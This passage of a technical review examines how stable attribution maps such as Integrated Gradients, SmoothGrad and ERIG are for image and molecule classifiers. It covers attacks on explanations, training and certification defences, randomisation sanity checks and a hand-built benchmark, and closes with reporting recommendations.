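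| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Attacks; four measures | Uniform Gradient, SmoothGrad, IG, gradient times input |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Attacks; four measures | IG first; the other three close together |
| Kamath and colleagues | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Random-sign noise; top-k intersection | Saliency, DeepLIFT, IG |
| Kamath and colleagues | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Random-sign noise; top-k intersection | DeepLIFT, IG, saliency |
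| Pesce and colleagues | ResNet-18 on ImageNet | One-step attack on 20% of candidate features; relative change in scores | DeepLIFT SHAP, saliency, IG |
| Pesce and colleagues | ViT-B16 on ImageNet | One-step attack on 20% of candidate features; relative change in scores | IG, saliency, DeepLIFT SHAP |
| Kiourti and colleagues | Good and bad networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays | Generated images with similar outputs; raw distance between maps | SmoothGrad second; IG and gradient times input among the less stable |

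## Changing the network or the method to make attributions more stable

In the comparisons so far, the same attribution method could be the most stable on one network and the least stable on another. Instability therefore seems to come partly from the network, and attempts to reduce it test this idea. If retraining the network makes an Integrated Gradients (IG) map steadier with the same method, the network was part of the problem. If a new formula gives steadier maps on an unchanged network, the old formula may have passed on too much noise, or the new one may respond less to everything.

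### Training against changes in attribution

*Robust Attribution Regularization* adds an IG penalty to ordinary training. For an image x with label y, the network minimises

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\big)$$

Here ℓ is the usual training loss, N(x, ε) is the set of perturbed images within the budget ε, and s measures the size of a list of scores. In this formula, IG uses the training image as its baseline and explains the change in the loss between that image and a perturbed copy.

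If s adds up the scores, completeness makes the sum equal to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the whole expression is then the largest loss in the neighbourhood, which is the standard objective for training a network to resist misclassification. But scores of 3 and −3 cancel in this sum, so the attributions could change a lot without adding to the penalty. Adding up absolute values instead gives 6. For a one-layer classifier, both choices of s give the same objective, because the worst perturbation makes every feature increase the loss, so no scores cancel.

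The researchers illustrate the effect with a photograph of a windflower. They used the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on IG maps from an ordinary network and from two networks trained with versions of the penalty:

| Training | Top-1,000 intersection | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.26 |
| IG-NORM | 58.8% | 0.67 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 60.1% | 0.70 |

One photograph can't show the typical gain, but they report significant improvements on images of digits, clothing, traffic signs and flowers. Their networks resisted misclassification about as well as networks trained only for that, and had consistently more stable attributions. IG was the attribution method throughout, so much of its instability on the ordinary networks must have come from the networks themselves.

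It is less clear why the penalty works. Suppose the loss behaves locally like max(x₁, x₂), and the input moves from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00). The IG scores between these two points are −0.005 and 0.005, which add only 0.01 to the penalty. Yet an IG map with a baseline of (0, 0) gives all the attribution to x₁ at the first point and all of it to x₂ at the second. The penalty mainly limits the size of the loss gradient near the training images, and doesn't specifically target the points where the gradient changes abruptly and a map can flip. Approximating IG by the first term of its sum turns the penalty into an older one on the size of the gradient.

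The optimisation was also unfinished, because the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped. The researchers took this as a sign that better training techniques or different architectures might improve the results.

### Penalising the input curvature

Wang and colleagues wanted a cheaper penalty that targets curvature directly. To first order, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian limits how far a small perturbation can change the gradient, so their Smooth Surface Regularization adds that eigenvalue to the loss:

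$$\ell(x,y) + \beta s \,\xi_{\max}(\tilde H), \qquad \tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{T}\big)W^{T}$$

The columns of W are the gradients of the class scores, p is the vector of class probabilities, and β and s set the strength of the penalty. The loss has a usable second derivative even in a ReLU network because it includes a softmax.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue has a simple form:

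$$\xi_{\max} = p_1(1-p_1)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the two gradients. Training can lower this by making the gradients more alike, which leaves less for an attacker to exploit. It can also lower it by making the network more confident: going from p₁ = 0.9 to p₁ = 0.99 shrinks the first factor from 0.09 to 0.0099. And because H̃ describes the loss inside one linear region, it leaves out the jumps at the borders between regions.

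Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with the same attacks they had used to compare the unmodified methods. All the attribution methods, including IG, were much more robust on nearly all measures. They also tried IG-NORM, but it was sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, so they reported the best of several attempts.

A penalty on the loss thus made IG maps more stable too, even though it involves no path or baseline. This fits the expansion of IG in terms of the Hessian, although that expansion depends on the curvature along the whole path, while the penalty applies only at the training images.

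### Larger learning rates

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that training with a large enough learning rate can lower input curvature without a penalty term. They call this implicit curvature regularization. The learning rate η controls how much each training step changes the network's weights.

A model with a single weight w shows how the learning rate η limits curvature. If the loss is ½aw², its curvature is a, and each step of gradient descent replaces w by (1 − ηa)w. When ηa exceeds 2, w grows in magnitude at every step and training can't settle at the minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore allows curvatures up to 20, while a rate of 0.5 allows only 4. For networks with many weights, Mehrpanah and colleagues rely on a similar result, that 2/η limits a measure of the total curvature when training is near convergence.

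That is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas attributions depend on the input. The first layer links the two because it multiplies the input by a weight matrix θ₁. Let v be the gradient of the output with respect to the result of that multiplication. The gradient with respect to the input is then θ₁ᵀv, and the gradient with respect to the weights is vxᵀ, which gives

$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|\theta_1\|^2}\,\|\nabla_x F\|^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_{\theta_1} F\|^2$$

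If a network's output barely responds to changes in the first-layer weights, it can't respond strongly to changes in the input, unless those weights are large compared with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues add similar terms for the later layers to get a factor c, and derive an upper limit of about 2/(ηc) on the input curvature, where η is the learning rate. They assume that c does not fall as the learning rate rises, and they found support for this in a small network trained on MNIST.

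The argument is incomplete because a lower ceiling on the curvature doesn't guarantee lower curvature. With c = 1, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 20 to 4, but the curvature could still rise from 3 to 4. According to the proof, the distance between the curvature and its ceiling shrinks as the learning rate grows, which makes such a rise possible. The case for larger learning rates therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

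#### ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scaled each attribution map to length 1 and searched for the perturbation that changed the scaled map the most. The sensitivity in the table is roughly the distance between the two scaled maps, so 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
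|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activation substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

On ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the map by about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the angle falls only from about 6 to 4 degrees. The larger learning rate made the maps as stable as the gradient penalty did, and the penalty made training about four times slower.

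The last row shows how little a stability score means by itself. Replacing the activations of the trained ResNet-50 made its maps perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing among ten classes. (β-smoothing avoids this loss of accuracy, but its maps could still describe a network that no longer recognises anything.)

The size of the gain depends on the starting point. Mehrpanah and colleagues deliberately set the lower learning rate well below the point where training becomes unstable, and it also gave worse accuracy. Someone who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore already have part of the benefit. Their attack also ran for only 10 steps, compared with 300 in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested IG and DeepLIFT too and report that the robustness of the different methods is highly correlated, which again suggests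 a shared cause in the network. They have not tried the approach on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers.

### Why attention maps often don't benefit

Attention weights in transformers provide another kind of heatmap, which many people read as an explanation. For each part of an image, the network computes similarity scores with all the other parts, then uses a softmax to turn them into positive weights that sum to 1.

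A larger learning rate tends to increase the magnitude of the weight matrices that produce the similarity scores. For example, suppose two patches have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and a perturbation swaps these scores. The first patch's weight only falls from 0.52 to 0.48. If training has made all the scores 100 times larger, the same swap reduces it from above 0.999 to below 0.001.

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this in terms of the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when attention is spread evenly and lowest when it is all on one patch. An attacker cannot change the weights much if a layer can produce only nearly even ones, but may be able to move attention from one patch to another if the layer can concentrate it. A flatter loss surface does not prevent this, so a change in training that makes gradient maps more stable can leave attention maps as fragile as before, or more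 fragile.

To check whether the softmax was responsible, they replaced it with a version of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. With a suitable activation function, larger learning rates then made the attention maps more stable too. This is good evidence that the softmax was responsible, but replacing it is inconvenient because the transformer must be retrained, and some activation functions work much less well.

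Another option is to divide the similarity scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A high temperature makes the weights more even and therefore more stable, but Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that it also makes the maps diffuse and uninformative. A recent variant of IG that computes its scores with a softmax and a temperature has the same trade-off.

### Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients

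Myana and colleagues leave the network alone and change the way the gradients along the path become scores. Their method, entropy-regularized IG (ERIG), divides the path from the baseline to the input into short steps. On each step the output changes by some amount δF, and the method shares this amount among the features:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta F^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

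Here gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point on the path, and τ is the temperature. The weights sum to 1 at every step, so the scores satisfy completeness.

The formula comes from a maximum-entropy argument and gives the most even way of sharing a step's change that still gives the sensitive features at least a certain weight on average. A low temperature τ assigns nearly all of the change to the features with the largest gradients, while a high one shares it almost equally. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3 for most tests because faithfulness and localization (how well the high scores fall on the object) are near their best at that value.

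A linear function shows how far this departs from IG. Let F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ − x₂, so that the third feature has no effect, and let the baseline be (0, 0, 0) and the input (2, 1, 5). The output rises by 1 from the baseline to the input, and the gradient is (1, −1, 0) everywhere.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| ERIG, τ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
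| ERIG, very large τ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ERIG gives x₂ a positive score although x₂ lowered the output, because squaring removes the sign of the gradient. It also gives credit to x₃, which violates the Dummy axiom. Myana and colleagues tested a variant that restores the signs. Its high scores overlapped the objects better, but it was less faithful and less stable on every ImageNet network.

The temperature τ also makes ERIG's result depend on the units of the input. Rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 doesn't change IG scores, but it divides every squared gradient by about 65,000, so ERIG's weights become almost equal unless the user lowers τ by the same factor.

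#### The bound on the weights

The theory behind ERIG splits the effect of a perturbation η into two parts. One comes from the change in the output along the path, and the other from the change in the weights. If the network's slope never exceeds L, its gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the path has length D, then for small perturbations

$$\|\Delta\,\mathrm{ERIG}\| \;\lesssim\; \Big(L + \tfrac12 K D\Big)\|\eta\| \;+\; \frac{L^2 K D}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\|$$

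The second term bounds the effect of changes in the weights. A softmax with temperature τ changes by at most 1/(2τ) times the change in its inputs, which here are the squared gradients. At a fraction t of the way along the path, the squared gradients change by at most 2LKt‖η‖, so the weights change by at most LKt‖η‖/τ. Multiplying this by LD, the maximum rate at which the output changes along the path, and averaging over t gives the second term.

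Raising τ shrinks the second term towards zero. The theorem therefore describes how the temperature affects ERIG, but it doesn't prove that ERIG is more stable than ordinary IG, because IG's first-order expansion already gives a bound with only the first term.

#### Scale and nearly even maps

Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with other methods on six ImageNet networks and five networks for a dataset of pet photographs. They report that ERIG's stability was on average about 47 times that of the next-best method, and up to four orders of magnitude better than IG's. For the main stability test, they tested 50 random perturbations of each of 100 ImageNet images, changing each input value by at most 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the attribution map.

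Most of this lead depends on the measure. Two of their three stability measures use the distance between the raw maps, so methods with small attribution scores do better on them, as they do on the measure of Kiourti and colleagues. The third, relative input stability, divides the change in the map by the length of the map and the change in the image by the length of the image. The table gives the factor by which ERIG did better in the ImageNet test.

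| Network | Raw distance, against IG | Relative change, against IG | Relative change, against the next-best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 8,000 | 28 | 12 |
| EfficientNet | 5,200 | 15 | 5.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 9,000 | 11 | 4.5 |
| ViT-Base | 1,600 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| EVA-02 | 9,800 | 84 | 7.3 |
| DeiT3 | 16,000 | 56 | 13 |

The rest of the difference comes from scale, since comparing the raw and relative figures suggests that ERIG maps are roughly 100 to 900 times smaller in magnitude than IG maps, depending on the network. For one vision transformer on the pet photographs, the order was reversed, with a relative change of 26 for ERIG and 10 for IG, and ERIG was the least stable of the six methods.

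Dividing by the length can still give a small value when the ranking changes in a nearly even map. Suppose the scores of four pixels go from (0.2501, 0.2500, 0.2500, 0.2499) to (0.2499, 0.2500, 0.2500, 0.2501). The relative change is less than 0.1%, but the highest and lowest pixels have swapped places. If a program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 for display, the map goes from (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1), and the reader sees a reversal.

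Some of the published figures suggest that ERIG maps are close to this case. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, so an even split of an output change of 1 would give each about 7 × 10⁻⁶. On ResNet101, the estimated noise in the map is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, a tiny fraction of that. When the squared gradients are small compared with τ, the weights are approximately

$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

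where N is the number of features and the bar denotes the average over them. The map is then a constant floor with a faint pattern of squared gradients on top.

The pattern still carries information. Myana and colleagues show that the weights concentrate on the stretches of the path where the output changes quickly, and that ERIG's high scores overlap the objects in the images about 24% better on average than those of the other methods. On faithfulness, ERIG beat IG in 17 of 18 comparisons on ImageNet but only matched IDGI, an earlier method that divides the change in output at each step among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. The approximation explains why ERIG did no better than IDGI, since these faithfulness tests use only the order of the features, and both methods order them largely by squared gradient.

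Myana and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for the worst perturbation, and ERIG was again far more stable than IG and IDGI. However, the attack tries to change the direction of the whole map, and a constant floor keeps that direction almost fixed even when the pattern on top changes. Top-k intersection and rank correlation ignore the floor, so they would better test whether the visible pattern is stable. ERIG is a promising way to reduce noise, but until someone runs that test, we can't tell much from its stability figures about how much harder it is to manipulate than IG.

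### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

The results for all these defences depend on the perturbations tested. Randomized smoothing, originally a technique for certifying predictions, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a search for perturbations. Wang and colleagues prove that if the output never exceeds B in size and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the image by a distance r changes the SmoothGrad map by at most 2Br/σ².

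This bound is loose. For a class probability (B = 1) and σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 10 when r = 0.32. A SmoothGrad map can't be longer than about 3.2 under these conditions, so two maps can't be more than about 6.4 apart, and the bound doesn't rule out any possible change.

A more useful certificate asks a yes-or-no question about each pixel. Add Gaussian noise to the image many times, compute the attribution map each time, and let q be the probability that the pixel is among the k highest-scored. Moving the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how fast q can change. If q is above one half, it stays above one half for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

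$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The same formula with 1 − q certifies that a pixel stays outside the top k more often than not. The argument treats the attribution method as a black box, so it covers saliency, DeepLIFT and IG alike.

With σ = 0.25 and q = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. The largest budget in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues was 8 levels per value. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by that much moves the image by about 12.2, or 38 times the certified radius. If the change is spread evenly over the image, the certificate covers only about a fifth of a level per value. It is more useful against changes to a few values, since it covers a change of up to 82 levels in a single value.

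More noise enlarges the radius for a given q, but the certificate applies to the smoothed decision, not to the map of the clean image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 64 pixel levels, already makes an image very grainy, and fine detail that appears in only some of the noisy maps is not certified. The resulting map also loses the order of the pixels within the top k and marks each pixel only as important, unimportant or undecided.

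The method also takes a lot of computation, because q has to be estimated from a finite sample of noisy maps. If a pixel is in the top k in all of 100 noisy maps, q is at least 0.93 with 99.9% confidence. For that confidence to cover all 50,176 pixels at once, a standard correction reduces this lower bound to 0.84 and the radius to about 0.25. Computing the 100 maps takes 100 gradients for gradient saliency and 10,000 for IG with 100 points on its path.

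Certified maps should also be compared with chance. A method that drew fresh random scores for every image would put each pixel in the top 1,000 about 2% of the time. Every pixel would then be certified as unimportant with a radius of about 0.51, larger than the radius for a pixel that is in the top 1,000 nine times out of ten. A high share of certified pixels is therefore a sign of a good explanation only if many of them are certified as important. IG may have few pixels certified as important when k is small, since much weaker noise displaced most of its top pixels in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues.

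## What unstable attributions imply for trusting explanations

The attack experiments suggest an argument against trusting attributions at all. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Two images look the same to a person, and the network gives them the same label.
2. The network therefore labels both images for the same reasons.
3. A good explanation gives those reasons, so it would be the same for both images.
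4. The attributions for the two images differ.
5. Attributions are therefore not good explanations.

The experiments leave little doubt that such pairs of images exist, although top-k intersection can exaggerate how much their maps differ. The weak point is the assumption that if a network gives both images the same label, it does so for the same reasons.

Attributions can differ sharply between two nearly identical cases and still be defensible for both. When the two nearly equal inputs of max(x₁, x₂) swap order, Integrated Gradients (IG) with a baseline of (0, 0) moves all the credit from one to the other. This is reasonable because the larger input determines the output, just as a correct explanation of an alarm would name whichever smoke detector set it off. A ReLU network contains many such switches, and two images that a person can't tell apart may lie on opposite sides of several.

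Ghorbani and colleagues report that the attacks left the predicted label unchanged and didn't significantly change the confidence of the prediction. The attacks therefore don't seem to work by causing a large change in the output that the label fails to show.

The argument also depends on each image having only one good explanation. If both detectors go off, an explanation that names only one is correct but incomplete. Two different attribution maps may likewise both be partly right.

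Despite these objections, a single map can't support a claim about visible features, such as a lesion or a dog's ear, if the reasons for a label change with details that nobody can see.

### A fragile network or a broken method

Ghorbani and colleagues say their attacks don't show that the methods are broken. The perturbed image is a different input, and its saliency map correctly gives the network's sensitivity there. On this view, the two maps differ because the network is fragile. The researchers add that attacks on explanations don't make explanations meaningless, just as attacks on predictions don't make neural networks useless.

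IG has a similar defence, because its scores still sum to the difference in output between each image and the baseline. The defence is sound but establishes little, since any formula correctly computes the quantity it defines. To be useful, that quantity must also answer the reader's question.

A clinician reads an attribution map of a pathology image to find where in the tissue the evidence of malignancy lies. Ghorbani and colleagues describe how the clinician might then examine that area, treat it, or look for similar features in other patients. Two nearly identical images of the same tissue should produce maps that highlight the same area. If they don't, the clinician shouldn't use the map to choose a biopsy site, whether the instability comes from the network or the attribution formula.

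An auditor is studying the network rather than the tissue, so an unstable map is useful evidence that the network's behaviour changes quickly around this input. But the auditor can't rely on one map to show what the network uses or ignores. In one example from Ghorbani and colleagues, changing pixel values by at most 8 levels moved the map's focus to a cloud above a trailer truck with every method they tried, although the network still labelled the image correctly. An auditor who saw only the second map might conclude that the network recognises trucks by the sky. It would be better to compare maps for many slightly altered copies of the image and rely only on what the maps have in common.

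Retraining a network can make its IG maps steadier without any change to the formula, so the network causes part of the instability. To show that a method is at fault, researchers need a network for which they already know which inputs determine the output.

### What stability adds and what it leaves out

A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable, and useless. Measuring faithfulness as well as stability exposes it. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure by Yeh and colleagues called infidelity, which compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that actually occurs:

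$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (F(x) - F(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the map and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. If F = 3x₁ + x₂ and a method always returns (0.5, 0.5), lowering x₁ by 1 gives a predicted fall of 0.5 but an actual fall of 3. Lowering x₂ by 1 gives the same predicted fall but an actual fall of 1. With the two changes equally likely, the infidelity is (6.25 + 0.25)/2 = 3.25. Both this map and the gradient, (3, 1), are perfectly stable here, but the gradient has an infidelity of 0 because it correctly describes the function.

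Yeh and colleagues also showed that smoothing a map reduces the most it can change when the input moves within a given distance and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase its infidelity. The trade-off between stability and faithfulness that Kiourti and colleagues asked about is therefore not inevitable.

Under some conditions, stability makes a map more accurate. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the gradient at an input with the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The gradient there is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the shortest route to a different label. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the input, and the boundary is d away, the two gradients differ by at most λd, or 0.1 when λ = 0.5 and d =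 0.2. In an ordinary ReLU network, the gradient at the input may instead be perpendicular to the extension of a boundary that lies somewhere else.

This guarantee covers gradient saliency. IG's path starts at a baseline that may be far from the input, so its attributions can also reflect decision boundaries that have little to do with that input. The researchers therefore propose starting the path at the nearest point on the decision boundary, although finding that point exactly is computationally very hard.

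### Randomising the weights

A constant map would stay the same even if someone replaced the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reset a trained network's weights to random values, working from the output layer down to the input, and recomputed the maps along the way. This took 17 stages for Inception v3. A map that stays the same throughout doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network.

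Gradient saliency passed the randomization test, and guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomized. The result for IG was mixed. In the IG map of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the absolute scores were still rank-correlated with the original ones. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

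The cause is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A linear model with five pixels and a black baseline of zeros is enough to show it:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained weights (the gradient) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| IG, trained | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Random weights (the gradient) | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| IG, random | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Both IG maps highlight pixels 3 and 4, and their absolute values even rank the pixels identically. Only the signs differ. Adebayo and colleagues give the same explanation: for a linear model with random weights, the gradient looks like white noise, while IG looks like a noisy copy of the input. (Their formula for this case has an extra factor of 1/2, which doesn't affect the point.)

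Some of the stability that Ghorbani and colleagues found for IG in their 2017 ranking may come from the image rather than the network. IG multiplies its averaged gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, and this factor helps keep the order of the scores steady both under a small perturbation and when the network's weights are random. They also took absolute values before comparing maps, so they measured IG in the form that depends least on what the network has learned.

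In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet the digit was still clearly visible in its IG maps, though with different signs. An analyst who saw only the maps could mistake them for legitimate explanations. The researchers also point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

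Later work disputes how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. It used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label only one of them. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer one to the other. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) criticizes the version of the tests that starts randomizing at the output layer.

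*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that the rank correlation for IG drops to nearly zero once the last layer is random, and found that DeepLIFT maps also respond to randomisation. Sarpong and Commey list IG as passing both of the 2018 tests, without mentioning the difference between signed and absolute scores. They do stress that passing is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a method is informative.

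### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues published impossibility theorems for feature attribution in 2024. As Sarpong and Commey summarize them, no method can satisfy completeness, linearity and a faithfulness-type requirement together. Integrated Gradients satisfies the first two.

A simple construction shows how the conflict can arise. Take any network F for which feature 1 has the value 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, and add

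$$h(x_1) = c\,x_1(x_1 - 1)$$

The function h is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so IG gives x₁ a score of 0 for h. By Linearity, F + h has the same IG scores as F. But the slope of h at x₁ = 1 is c, which can be any number. For F = x₁ and c = −3, both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and IG gives x₁ a score of 1 in both. A small increase in x₁ from 1 raises the output of F but lowers the output of F + h, whose slope there is −2.

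Someone who has only the IG score and considers both networks equally likely can only guess which way the output will move. With only one feature, DeepLIFT must give the same score of 1 to satisfy completeness. The signed gradients, 1 and −2, show the direction, but the gradient method doesn't satisfy completeness.

The construction shows that networks can behave this way, but doesn't establish how often trained ones do. If a network is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, the IG score is a good guide to the slope. Even when it isn't, IG still measures how much the feature contributed to the change in output from the baseline. But it would be a mistake to read that score as a prediction of what happens when the feature changes a little, even if the attribution map were perfectly stable.

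Different methods may therefore legitimately produce different attributions. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An auditor who gets different maps from IG and gradient saliency can't infer that either method is malfunctioning.

### Attributions checked against known rules

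With most trained networks, nobody knows the correct attribution. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. These networks process a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and each detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. Each network made no errors when tested on molecules with its motif and on more than five million without it. A correct attribution should rank the motif's atoms above all the others.

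Each network had two alternative final steps. One takes the largest value any atom produces, and the other combines the atoms' values into an output that never exceeds 1. The table gives the average probability that a random motif atom scores higher than a random non-motif atom. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Largest value | Output limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
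| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

With the limited output, the network saturates on any molecule that contains the motif, so only IG gives any information. This is the strongest evidence so far that robustness to saturation matters, although Matuszek and colleagues designed the networks themselves. With the largest-value step, the gradient reaches only one copy of the motif, so all three methods miss any others.

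IG also made mistakes that can't be blamed on a fragile network or an attacker. With the limited output, it ranked the atoms perfectly for every test molecule on 11 of the 14 networks, but on another it misranked atoms in about 15% of the molecules. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the motif scored higher than a nitrogen group inside it. Moving that carbon alone from the baseline to its full value never changed the output. But the carbon briefly affected the gradient near the point on IG's path where the network's decision flips, and IG added this effect to the carbon's score.

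Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make this worse. It detects the same motif as one of the 14 but passes extra, redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. It makes identical predictions for real molecules, yet the share of molecules whose atoms IG ranked perfectly fell from 100% to 7.6%. The average probability fell only to 0.97, so most motif atoms still ranked high. IG's implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the axiom covers only networks that agree on every possible input. IG's path runs through fractional atoms, which don't exist in chemistry, and the two networks can differ on those inputs.

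Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods, and they make no claim about how common these errors are in trained networks. Their motifs exclude rings, and they didn't test DeepLIFT. But the benchmark does show that IG can produce a misleading map even when a network follows a simple, reliable rule, which settles one point in the dispute over whether the networks are fragile or the methods are broken.

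### Accidental noise and deliberate manipulation

Attributions can also change by accident. Cameras and scanners add noise, so a second exposure can produce a different map if the image lies near a border between linear regions. Ghorbani and colleagues name measurement bias as one possible source of such changes, but they used artificial noise in their experiments, as did Kamath, Pesce and their colleagues in later tests. These tests make accidental instability plausible in practice but don't measure how often it misleads people.

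To manipulate an explanation, an adversary must be able to alter the input before it reaches the model, and needs either the network's gradients or access to its predictions and attribution maps. They also need a reason to change the explanation but not the prediction. Someone who can alter a medical image might prefer to change the diagnosis. Attacking the explanation makes more sense when the label has to stay correct to avoid suspicion, and Ghorbani and colleagues worry about an attacker who draws a doctor's attention away from the relevant part of an image. An attacker can change less in a loan application, because a changed income is easier to notice than a slightly changed pixel.

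Ghorbani, Dombrowski, Vitrack Tamam, Pesce and their colleagues all showed in experiments that attributions can be manipulated, but none of them reports an attack on a system in use. Someone who controls the model can also train it to give misleading attributions.

If only accidental changes to the input are a concern, recomputing the attribution map for several copies of the input with realistic noise is a reasonable test. If an attacker is plausible, random noise is too weak a test, and the user should run an actual attack or ask for a certified attribution.

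### Checks before relying on a map

The most detailed recommendations come from Sarpong and Commey, whose July 2026 survey proposes ten things that a study should report. They illustrate the checklist with an imagined IG study:

| What to report | Example for IG |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | Single pixels |
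| Baseline | Heavily blurred copy of the image |
| What it means for a feature to be absent | It takes its baseline value |
| Path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 points |
| Axioms satisfied and violated | Satisfies completeness, Sensitivity, implementation invariance, Linearity and symmetry |
| Approximation error and randomness | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 points |
| Result of a randomisation test | Passes when the weights are randomised layer by layer |
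| At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score 0.74; largest change 0.18 within a distance of 0.02 |
| Failure modes that may apply | Saturation; unrealistic images along the path |

The insertion score measures how quickly the output rises as pixels return to the blurred image, highest-scored first.

Two of the example's entries need more detail to be useful. For "passes", a study should also report whether the test compared signed or absolute scores, since IG did well on one and badly on the other in 2018. A largest change of 0.18 means little without the length of the map. The checklist also accepts any stability measure, so a study could satisfy it without trying an attack. The checklist is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

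One recommendation for when two methods disagree is to check that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare the baselines and the approximation errors. A disagreement is worth reporting as real only if it remains after these checks.

For text classifiers, they recommend a test by Bastings and colleagues that brings some of WOMBAT's certainty to trained networks. The researcher plants a known shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, confirms that the network uses it, and checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. This shows only whether the method would find shortcuts of that kind.

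For medicine and other high-stakes fields, Sarpong and Commey favour running several methods side by side and testing the maps with the experts who will use them. They note that tests with experts are still rare, although often the most relevant to real decisions.
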